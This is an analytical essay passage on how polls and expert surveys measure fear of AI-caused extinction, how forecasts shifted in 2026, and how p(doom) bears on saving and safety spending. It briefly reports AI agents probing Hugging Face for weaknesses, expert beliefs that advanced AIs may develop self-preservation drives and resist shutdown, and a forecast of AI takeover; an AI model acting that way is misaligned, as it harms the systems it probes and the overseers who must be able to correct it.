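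Two more polls came out in September 2026. The research company Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults, on 30 September.

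| Date | What people said | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2026 (Quinnipiac) | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% |
| September 2026 (Politico) | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| April 2023 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| April 2023 | At least somewhat likely that AI will end the human race | 44% |
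| May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| September 2026 (Politico) | "Almost certain" | 17% |
| August 2025 | AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 16% |

Some of the variation comes from differences in dates and respondents, but much of it must come from the wording. "Could potentially threaten" contains two hedges, and humanity can overcome a threat to its survival. "Somewhat likely" is weaker than "likely". Respondents to the August 2025 question had to compare AI with other dangers, and 55 percent chose nuclear war.

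The 63 percent in the Politico poll combines 17 percent who were "almost certain", 20 percent who saw a "significant" risk and 26 percent who saw a "moderate" one. News reports rounded the total up to about two-thirds. Landymore (2026) then titled an article on the poll *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, although the largest of the three groups had chosen the word "moderate".

A poll about survival may also measure fears that have little to do with misaligned AI. Quinnipiac found that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own. Some of the 73 percent were probably thinking of terrorists or dictators. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans do worry that AI will act on its own to harm people, but that worry can include many harms short of extinction.

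The list of possible answers affects polls about policy too. When the Politico poll offered a choice between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48 percent chose to pause and 31 percent chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47 percent chose slowing down, while only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Politicians on either side could cite one of these polls as evidence of whether Americans want to stop AI.

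Pollsters can test whether their wording matters. After people criticised its first poll in April 2023, YouGov suspected that earlier questions had primed respondents to worry, since one mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". In a second poll, it moved that question after the one about extinction, let respondents say that extinction by AI was impossible, and listed AI alongside eight other dangers. In both polls, 46 percent were concerned.

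YouGov also randomly assigned people to one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support for the pause was 57 percent when the question gave no arguments, 61 percent when it mentioned technology leaders' warnings, and 60 percent when it also included the critics' reply. With only about 330 people in each group, a four-point difference could easily be chance, so the warning may have had a small effect or none.

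The answers to the same poll show an error like those Tversky and Kahneman found. Only 43 percent of respondents were concerned about the end of the human race in general, but 66 percent were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it and 46 percent about AI ending it.

### The trend since 2023

For most of the period since ChatGPT's release, YouGov found no steady rise in concern about extinction. The share of adults who were very or somewhat concerned fell from 46 percent in April 2023 to 43 percent in November, when YouGov polled 1,989 people. It was 37 percent in March 2025 and back to 43 percent at the end of June, as YouGov (2025) reported from a poll of 1,112 adult citizens. People were slightly less worried about extinction in June 2025 than in April 2023, although AI had improved enormously and warnings about it had become far more common.

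YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent by September 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, going from 45 percent to 44. This suggests that the two groups did not hear the same warnings or were not equally persuaded by them.

Perhaps liberals heard more warnings, or had more trust in the people giving them. President Trump has dismissed fears of extinction and made AI development an economic priority, so some people may have based their view of AI on their view of the president. In that case, following their own side would explain part of the rise in liberals' concern and why conservatives' concern stayed flat. The polls can't distinguish between these explanations.

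The gap between the parties probably opened before September. In August 2025, Democrats were slightly less likely than Republicans to pick AI as a probable cause of extinction, by 12 percent to 18. In February and March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, and 46 percent of Democrats were concerned, compared with 37 percent of Republicans. The comparison is rough because more than half of Democrats in the August poll used one of their three choices on climate change, which left less room for AI.

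Party matters less for the strongest beliefs. In the Politico poll, 70 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, but the two groups were equally likely to be "almost certain". The party gap is wider when the question leaves out extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious" in a poll of 18–21 September.

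### Why one viral warning can't explain September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September, five days before the Politico poll began, but other warnings came out in the same few days. Landymore mentions an essay, endorsed by Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. People might react quite differently to a stranger's resignation than to public agreement among three of the industry's most powerful men, and a single poll can't show which of them affected the results.

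AI breakthroughs also made headlines in the same weeks, and companies were disclosing security incidents. On the day The Express Tribune covered the poll, it also ran a story about OpenAI's agents probing Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before a major hack. Quinnipiac introduced its results by referring to recent warnings about rogue AI agents. Someone who became more worried in September may have been responding to evidence of what AI systems had done rather than to predictions about them.

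To measure the effect of the resignation alone, a pollster would have needed to ask the same question just before 8 September and again a day or two after, before anything else happened. The closest available polls are much further apart. In March 2026, 55 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and in September 53 percent did. The answer barely changed through the warnings and incidents of the summer and early autumn. But the question is about daily life, and someone could become much more afraid of superintelligence without expecting their own daily life to get worse.

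Americans had turned against AI well before Coxon spoke. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the March figure was up 11 points on the previous April and that worries about jobs and education were growing. Gallup (2026) also found, before the resignation, that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after improving for two years, with the largest change among young adults. A frightening post on X in September reached many people who already disliked AI and may have been readier to believe it.

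People could believe the industry's warnings without trusting the industry. In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, while 26 percent thought such warnings were marketing. Yet 74 percent told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These answers are compatible, because a person can think an executive is sincerely frightened and still think the decision shouldn't be left to that executive.

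### Concern without priority

In the scenario described in *AI 2027*, the future of humanity is decided in 2027. *AI 2027* still predicted that only 4 percent of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's open-ended poll that year.

The Argument's poll from early summer 2026 suggests that this was a sensible guess. It found that 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. Twenty-five percent of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

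That leaves about 2 percent of voters who called extinction likely and also made AI a top issue. About 7 percent of those who called extinction likely made AI a top issue, compared with about 5 percent of other voters, but the figures are too heavily rounded for the difference to mean much. Voters who think AI will probably end the human race seem hardly more likely than others to treat it as a political priority.

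The Argument's headline that these voters "don't care" goes too far. A voter with a sick child and a rent increase might rank health care and housing first and still care about AI. Others may expect extinction to be a century away, or think that no politician can prevent it. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger remains theoretical to voters until it affects their own lives. They point out that voters oppose banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already widespread. Jain expects opinion to shift quickly if the harm becomes real, as opinion on abortion did after the US Supreme Court overturned the right to it in 2022.

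A simpler explanation is that many people who tell a pollster that extinction is likely are expressing a bad feeling about AI. They agree with the alarming statement they are offered, but they don't believe it the way they believe their rent is going up. In YouGov's 2023 poll, a quarter of Americans said it was at least somewhat likely that an alien invasion would wipe out humanity, though presumably very few of them were preparing for one.

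People do support AI rules that require nothing of them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 91 percent thought it was important for the country to set guardrails. A politician who supports such rules will find wide agreement, but the evidence from the summer suggests that few voters will choose a candidate because of them.

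### Whether AI 2027 changed public opinion

None of the three exposure studies isolates the effect of *AI 2027*. Hoes and Gilardi ran theirs in 2024, before it existed. Polls can show only that concern rose around the time the scenario came out, on 3 April 2025. YouGov's measure of concern about extinction rose from 37 percent in March that year to 43 percent at the end of June.

The rise is not much larger than sampling error. The June poll had a margin of error of about 4 points, and if the March poll had a similar one, the margin for the difference between them is nearly 6. Even if concern did rise, *AI 2027* can't have directly caused much of the increase. A six-point rise would mean about 16 million more concerned American adults, but the *AI 2027* website had almost one million early visitors. If they had all been different American adults who finished the scenario and became concerned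 for the first time, the national figure would have risen by less than half a percentage point.

Retellings could have brought the scenario to many more people, but the video that drew millions of views came out in July, after the June poll. Answers to another YouGov question fit poorly with a sudden effect. The share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society had already risen from 34 percent in December 2024 to 40 percent in March, before the launch, and was 41 percent in April. It reached 47 percent by June, but AI products, job worries and other news could explain that increase at least as easily as a 71-page forecast.

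The scenario may still have had influence. A text can matter a great deal by changing the minds of a few thousand officials, journalists and researchers, too few for a national poll of a thousand people to detect. The Harvard study suggests that newcomers to the subject who spend an hour on the arguments may raise their estimates noticeably. But people who read a long scenario about AI are self-selected, like those who go to a talk about it.

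We also don't know how long such effects last. Hoes and Gilardi, Hou and colleagues, and Kestin and Soares all measured people's views on the day of the warning. Someone who rates the danger higher just after reading about it may return to their old opinion within a week, or may read more and grow steadily more worried. The only hint comes from YouGov's trend. Concern was at 46 percent in April 2023, just after prominent technologists called for a pause in AI training, and was nine points lower two years later. That drop is consistent with the effect of the warnings wearing off, but other events in those two years could also explain it.

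### How common near-certainty is

In the Politico poll, 17 percent of Americans chose "almost certain", which is the best available estimate of how many people are nearly sure of catastrophe. If that figure is right, more than 40 million adults hold this view. But neither Landymore nor The Express Tribune quotes the whole question, and both say it asked whether AI "could" destroy humanity. A person can be almost certain that AI could do so, as nuclear weapons could, and still think it improbable that it will.

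It is also doubtful that people hold these beliefs strongly. In June, only 6 percent of voters ranked AI among their top two issues. The two polls used different samples and September was a frightening month, but unless priorities had changed a great deal over the summer, most of the people who were "almost certain" in September would not have ranked the end of humanity among their top two. People who are nearly certain and act on it are probably much rarer than one in six.

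## What forecasts and warnings do to expert opinion

Experts hear the same warnings as the public, along with technical arguments that the public seldom sees, and some know the forecasters personally. It is hard to say whether the warnings change their minds, partly because surveys have counted very different groups of people as experts.

Machine learning researchers know how today's systems work and where they fail, but most have never had their forecasts scored. AI safety researchers know the arguments about loss of control best, and many chose the job because those arguments worried them. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, are good at estimating probabilities but may know little about AI.

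The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checks predictions that 169 superforecasters and subject experts made in 2022. The two groups did about equally well overall on 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025, so past accuracy isn't a reason to trust one group over the other. Both had underestimated AI progress.

### How likely experts think catastrophe is

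The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to Kestin and Soares, who adapted this question for their Harvard audience, 1,321 researchers answered it. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent.

The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent. Their median is 5 percent and their mean is 16.4 percent, close to the real figures. Without the researcher who answered 80, the median would still be 5 percent, but the mean would fall to 9.3 percent. A reporter could truthfully write either that the typical researcher sees a one in twenty chance of catastrophe or that the average estimate is about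 one in six, and readers would get a very different impression from each.

The survey team invited about 20,000 researchers, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective and that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, answers in its *FAQ* that it asked about such outcomes in four wordings and got similar results. The median was 5 percent for three of them and 10 percent for the other.

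This shows that the exact wording made little difference, but it doesn't answer Dietterich's objection, since all four wordings raised the subject of extinction. Only about 14 percent of the people invited took part. If those who declined were mostly unworried, the median is too high, though people of every opinion also ignore surveys because they are busy.

Surveys can avoid prompting people by letting them describe their worries in their own words. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, written by the team member who sorted the answers, reports that existential risk was not among the ten most common concerns and that only 3 percent said it worried them most. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54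 percent of the researchers thought AI had more benefits than risks, and 9 percent thought the reverse. The team collected the answers in the summer of 2024, so they are out of date.

The two surveys are compatible. Someone who gives extinction a 5 percent chance can still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Many voters who told pollsters that extinction was likely also ranked other issues higher.

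The newest comparable estimates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of computer scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers who answer new questions every month. In May and June 2026, they estimated the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10 percent of the world's people die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives their median answers for slow and for rapid AI progress up to 2030. The table compares these with the 2023 figure and the answers of 59 attendees at a February 2026 meeting of AI safety leaders.

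| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| Expert panel, mid-2026, if progress is slow | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, mid-2026, if progress is rapid | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

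We can't tell from the panel's answers whether experts have become more worried since 2023, because the panel was asked about a different outcome from the one in the 2023 survey. An AI that took control without killing many people would count in the 2023 survey but not in the panel's question. An AI-caused disaster that killed a billion people, but from which the rest recovered, would count only in the panel's question. The safety leaders' median is five times that of the 2023 researchers. We would expect a higher median from people who had chosen to work on the problem.

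The panel's figures also show how an expert's p(doom) can rise without any new argument about misalignment. An expert who accepts both of the panel's medians and thinks rapid progress is 20 percent likely and slow progress 80 percent likely would have an overall estimate of 3.6 percent. If a series of breakthroughs convinced them that rapid progress was 60 percent likely, their estimate would rise to 6.8 percent, even though their p(doom) for each rate of progress hadn't changed.

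Two other surveys sound more alarming, but they don't measure how likely experts think extinction is. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, which need not mean extinction. The experts could revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's (the Delphi method), so some of their agreement may come from influencing each other. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. A researcher might favour that because of job losses or cyberattacks, or because even a 5 percent chance of extinction seems far too high.

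### Field's survey and reading experiment

Field (2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*) asked 111 AI experts about their beliefs and how well they knew AI safety ideas. About two thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry, and 9 percent, or about ten people, were AI safety researchers.

Their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, and that people overstate catastrophic risks. Those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.29 on whether we can always turn AIs off, compared with 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for industry staff.

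Many people did not fit neatly into either cluster. Field found that 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both statements. Someone can reasonably hold both views if they think the danger is real but smaller than people generally claim.

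Field also found that many experts did not know AI safety terms such as Bostrom's "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal leads an AI to protect itself. Field writes in the abstract that only 21 percent had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21 percent knew it well or fairly well, and another 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Experts who knew the term were somewhat less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

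It is at least as plausible that the worry comes first, since people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The correlation was also weak, at −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. The few safety researchers in the sample could produce much of the correlation on their own, because knowing these terms is part of their job. Most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship programme where Field carried out the study.

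Suppose that among 100 ordinary experts, 20 know the term and 80 don't, and half of each group thinks the risks are overstated, so familiarity with the term makes no difference to their opinions. If ten safety researchers join the sample, and all of them know the term and disagree that the risks are overstated, then 33 percent of those who know the term think the risks are overstated, compared with 50 percent of those who don't. The gap arises entirely because the sample now includes ten people who chose to work on safety.

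Experts can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Most of Field's experts were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", but 51 percent agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control. Safety researchers, in turn, knew less than the others about some standard machine-learning concepts.

Field included an experiment to test whether reading causes concern. Participants rated nine statements about AI before and after reading one of four short texts, assigned at random. One text came from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, one from an essay on AI alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and one from an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy. The fourth, a *Wired* article about blocking malicious uses of AI, served as a comparison because it did not mention AGI or extinction.

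Readers became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the four texts had similar effects. Participants rated Russell's text the most convincing. One participant, apparently describing Aschenbrenner's text, complained that it extrapolated naively from a graph and said that anyone with scientific training knows not to do that.

Field thinks the result supports the idea that experts have robust worldviews and may become defensive when challenged. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text. Hoes and Gilardi needed thousands of participants to detect shifts of about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, so Field would probably have missed shifts that small. The participants also read for less than five minutes, and some may already have known the arguments. We can fairly conclude that a short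 extract from an influential forecast does not transform expert opinion. None of the ten self-described experts at the Harvard event raised their estimates after an hour, either.

### Which premises divide experts

If unfamiliarity isn't the main reason experts disagree, they may be disagreeing over particular steps in their arguments. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast said about AI. They sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, beliefs about cause and effect, definitions and values. On existential risk, they compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones.

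The two sides disagreed mostly about forecasts and about cause and effect, and rarely about current facts. Guests discussing friendships with AI, by contrast, disagreed more about what counts as a real human connection and how much it matters.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1 percent, while another, Roman Yampolskiy, has put it at 99 percent. Koçak and colleagues show that both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do now. But LeCun expects capabilities to improve gradually and spread quickly through the industry, so that nobody gains a lasting advantage and defences keep up. He thinks personal AI assistants, for instance, will block manipulative AIs much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. In his view, such control would require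 the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more, and a single failure could be final.

New evidence can narrow only part of this disagreement. If AI improves much faster than LeCun expected, he has a reason to change that forecast. But he could still think that people will recover from failures. Changing his mind about that would take different evidence, such as a serious loss of control that nobody managed to reverse.

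The analysis covers podcast guests, who are better known and probably more opinionated than most researchers. Language models filled in premises that speakers left unstated, although people checked the results for thirty speakers. The arguments guests give in public may also not be the ones that convinced them. A guest could have adopted a high p(doom) from a respected friend and learned the supporting premises afterwards.

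### Forecasters' record on 2025

In early 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to predict how far AI would advance that year. In its review of the results, Epoch AI describes the 421 participants as mostly junior and quite worried. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three quarters gave such machines more than a 10 percent chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

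| What they predicted for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, programming | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
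| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

Despite being this worried, the group did not overestimate AI progress in every area. Its forecasts were too high for programming, very close on two tests and too low on two others, and actual revenue was almost double the forecast. The participants also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from biological and similar weapons to "high", which it did. They most clearly overestimated how much the public would care.

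Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Epoch AI's review suggests one reason is that two people can predict the same test scores but disagree about what the scores mean, since a system that does well on tidy research tasks may still be unable to run a research project. A good record for 2025 is therefore a reason to trust someone's forecasts of test scores, but little reason to trust their forecast of AGI and almost no reason to trust their p(doom).

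The review was a joint project with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, both of which take rapid AI progress seriously. But the predictions and most of the results are public, so critics can check them.

### Why experts changed their minds in 2026

Expert timelines had shortened before *AI 2027* came out. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the typical researcher thought machines would probably be able to do every task better than people by 2060, and in the 2023 survey the date was 2047. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, but no scenario as famous as *AI 2027* was. However, the second survey reached nearly four times as many people, so differences in who replied may explain part of the change. The dates also depend heavily on wording. When the 2023 survey asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks.

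A year after *AI 2027* appeared, its dates had not become the expert consensus. In April and May 2026, the median member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year for it was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

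Events then moved faster than the panel had expected. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives a median probability of 60 percent that AI would solve, or help to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026, as reported in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. This was consistent with the forecast, but if an expert spread that 60 percent evenly over fifteen years, each year had only a 4 percent chance of bringing the first success. An expert who had thought such an early success so unlikely had good reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

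Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he says he now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He attributes the change to AI's progress in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and to what that progress implies for automating AI research. He also cites METR's finding that AI was speeding up work at Anthropic.

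Patel had interviewed Kokotajlo and Alexander about *AI 2027* on the day it came out, so he knew the scenario as well as almost anyone outside the team that wrote it. But he kept his longer timelines for more than a year, then changed them within about three months of the breakthroughs in mathematics. That timing is much better explained by evidence than by contagion. However, Patel also says he had been debating the question with people on and off the podcast, and he thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working with him on significant parts of the essay. The *AI 2027* team may therefore have helped him interpret the breakthroughs.

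Patel did not adopt all of their outlook, either. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he recalls arguing for a year and a half that models' poor ability to learn limits their usefulness at work. He still thinks it naive to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all office jobs.

Other people changed their minds in the same few weeks. Mowshowitz describes many forecasters, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, reconsidering their timelines after METR's report, though he also found many sceptics. Häggström writes in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that he had already shortened his timelines because of recent events, and shortened them further after hearing Christiano tell Patel that AIs might plausibly take over within 6 to 12 months. He summarises Christiano's reasons but also says that Christiano's qualifications give his words considerable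 weight, so evidence and deference both seem to have contributed to Häggström's shorter timelines.

These revisions came close together because the news behind them did, and a shared shift after strong new evidence does not show that forecasters influenced one another. If a hundred doctors change a treatment in the month after a large clinical trial, most of them have probably responded to the trial. The shift could still be a mistake, because several of the forecasters relied on the same METR estimate. If that estimate is too high, their forecasts are all wrong in the same direction.

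Experts also disagreed considerably after seeing the same evidence. Ege Erdil and Kokotajlo had both seen the events of 2026 when they met on Patel's podcast in late November. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20 percent, or odds of one to four, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. To reach 50 percent, Erdil would need new evidence about four times as likely if an explosion is coming by then as if it isn't.

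According to Patel, the two agreed that this was not a huge difference and that either figure was high enough for society to need a serious plan. They also disagreed about how well future AIs would treat people, and how much the fairly pleasant behaviour of current AIs should reassure us. Erdil used to argue for timelines of several decades, but his median for full automation is now 2040. Even a prominent sceptic of short timelines therefore seems to have moved towards earlier dates, without accepting Kokotajlo's.

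### What repeated surveys of the same experts could show

Unlike surveys that question different people each time, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel puts some questions to the same people more than once, so its results can separate a change of mind from a change in who answers. In the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, its members rated, on a ten-level scale, the impact they expected AI to have by 2040. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

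The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that 74 percent of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer after nine months of rapid AI progress and frequent warnings. Another 15 percent moved up by more than one level, while 11 percent moved down by more than one level, having become less impressed. This doesn't look like a belief spreading quickly through a group, but the second round came before the mathematical breakthroughs and Coxon's resignation.

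To find out what changes experts' opinions, the panel could ask its members the same questions just before and just after a major event, and also ask what they had read and whom they had listened to. Separate questions about how soon AGI will arrive and how likely catastrophe is if it does would help, because a breakthrough in mathematics should change answers about timing much more than answers about catastrophe. If members who had heard a famous researcher's warning gave earlier dates and a higher chance of catastrophe, while members who knew only about the breakthrough just gave earlier dates, the warning would be the likely cause of the increased concern about catastrophe. Even then, the researcher might have persuaded them with a good argument rather than by being famous.

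The panel began in June 2025, two months after *AI 2027* came out, so its records can't show what experts believed before the scenario reached them. Researchers could still use the panel to study how the same people respond to the next such scenario.

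## What follows when a speculative scenario is treated as established

Most voters who tell pollsters that AI will probably end humanity don't rank it among the issues that matter most to them. But some people do act on the belief, and critics of scenarios such as *AI 2027* worry about the consequences. Their worry amounts to this argument:

1. Some people treat a speculative scenario as nearly certain.
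2. They act on it in ways that are costly to reverse.
3. Those acts would be mistaken at the probability the evidence supports.
4. Treating the scenario as established therefore leads people into costly mistakes.

Yudkowsky and Soares are that sure of the outcome if anyone builds a superintelligence with present techniques. Some of the 17 percent of Americans who chose "almost certain" in the Politico poll may be that sure too. Hardly anybody claims to be sure of one particular story, with its thefts and treaties, though a reader can confuse that with being sure of the outcome. The other two premises depend on what these people do, and on how probable a catastrophe has to be before each act makes sense. An act can be a mistake even if the catastrophe then happens, just as staking a house on one roll of a die is a bad decision even if the right number comes up.

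### When the probability changes the decision

Suppose a dollar saved today will be worth three times as much to its owner as a dollar spent now if ordinary life continues, and nothing if a catastrophe comes first. If the chance of catastrophe is p, the saved dollar is worth 3 × (1 − p) on average, compared with 1 for the dollar spent now. Saving is better as long as p is below two-thirds.

| Chance of catastrophe | Average value of a saved dollar | Better choice |
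| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $2.85 | Save |
| 20% | $2.40 | Save |
| 50% | $1.50 | Save |
| 95% | $0.15 | Spend |

A reader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent saves, while one who puts it at 95 percent spends, and both have done the arithmetic correctly. If the evidence supports 20 percent, the second reader loses an average of $1.40 in value for every dollar spent instead of saved. Even someone who puts the chance at 50 percent should keep saving.

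Real savers can also save less without stopping altogether, and a moderate p(doom) is a reason to save only slightly less. Economists often assume that doubling a person's spending adds the same satisfaction however much they spent before. On that assumption, someone who would save half their money if there were no risk should save 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, and about 5 percent if it is 95 percent.

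Whether to save depends partly on the chance that savings become worthless before their owner needs them, so someone who retires in 2040 can't use a p(doom) for the whole century. Savings might also become more valuable if AI goes well. In the economic model of *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households that expect transformative AI save more, because wealth will buy them a larger share of the AI labour. According to the paper, the model's extreme savings rates probably overstate what real people would do. Still, if a saved dollar were worth five times as much in the futures without a catastrophe, saving would make sense as long as the probability of catastrophe was below 80 percent.

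Safety testing is a different kind of decision because it can make the catastrophe less likely. Suppose a testing programme costs $1 billion and would prevent one in twenty catastrophes, each of which would do $10 trillion of harm. If the probability of catastrophe without the programme is 10 percent, the programme prevents $50 billion of harm on average, fifty times its cost. It pays for itself at any probability above 0.2 percent. A person can therefore support such a programme without finding *AI 2027* likely, or even plausible in its details.

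The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that, as a general rule, the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He suggests the risk in commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit for a technology that might threaten the species. In 2023, AI researchers' median estimate of the risk from AI was 5 percent, which is 500,000 times that limit.

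One objection to this rule, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone could block any project by describing a large enough disaster. Price agrees that the objection is reasonable in general, but replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

His rule helps us decide when to pay attention, but not which policy to choose. A government still has to ask whether a measure would reduce the risk and what it would cost, and testing might be justified when a ban on AI research isn't. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a set of economic models of advanced AI and finds that society spends far too little on AI safety, even under fairly conservative assumptions. But the results are extremely sensitive to how averse people are to risk, so a government can't use them to decide how much more to spend.

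### Savings, study and distress

The best evidence that fear of catastrophe affects saving comes from the Cold War. At the end of 1983, 52 percent of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was at least 50 percent. By 1989 the figure was 29 percent. Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used telephone surveys from 1990 and found that people who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving. The link remained after they controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

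An earlier comparison of twenty rich countries, *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, found a similar pattern. When the share of people who thought a world war was likely was 10 percent higher, the net private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower. With so few countries, a difference that large probably partly reflects other differences between them. Both results are correlations, and people who save little for other reasons may also be gloomier about the future.

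The war did not come, and anyone who saved less because they feared it had less money in old age. This doesn't prove that the fear was unreasonable in 1983. Many of the people who put the chance of war at 50% should have kept saving, if returns were similar to those in the example above.

Evidence about AI is thinner. The Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* (2026) draws on surveys of American workers in December 2024 and December 2025. Those worried about losing their own job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings the next year. Economists would normally expect the opposite, since people who fear a layoff have a reason to save. The researchers suggest that some of these workers were already short of money. Money troubles could easily produce a link between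 worry about AI and low saving. The surveys asked about job loss, not extinction, so they don't show that belief in AI doom reduces saving.

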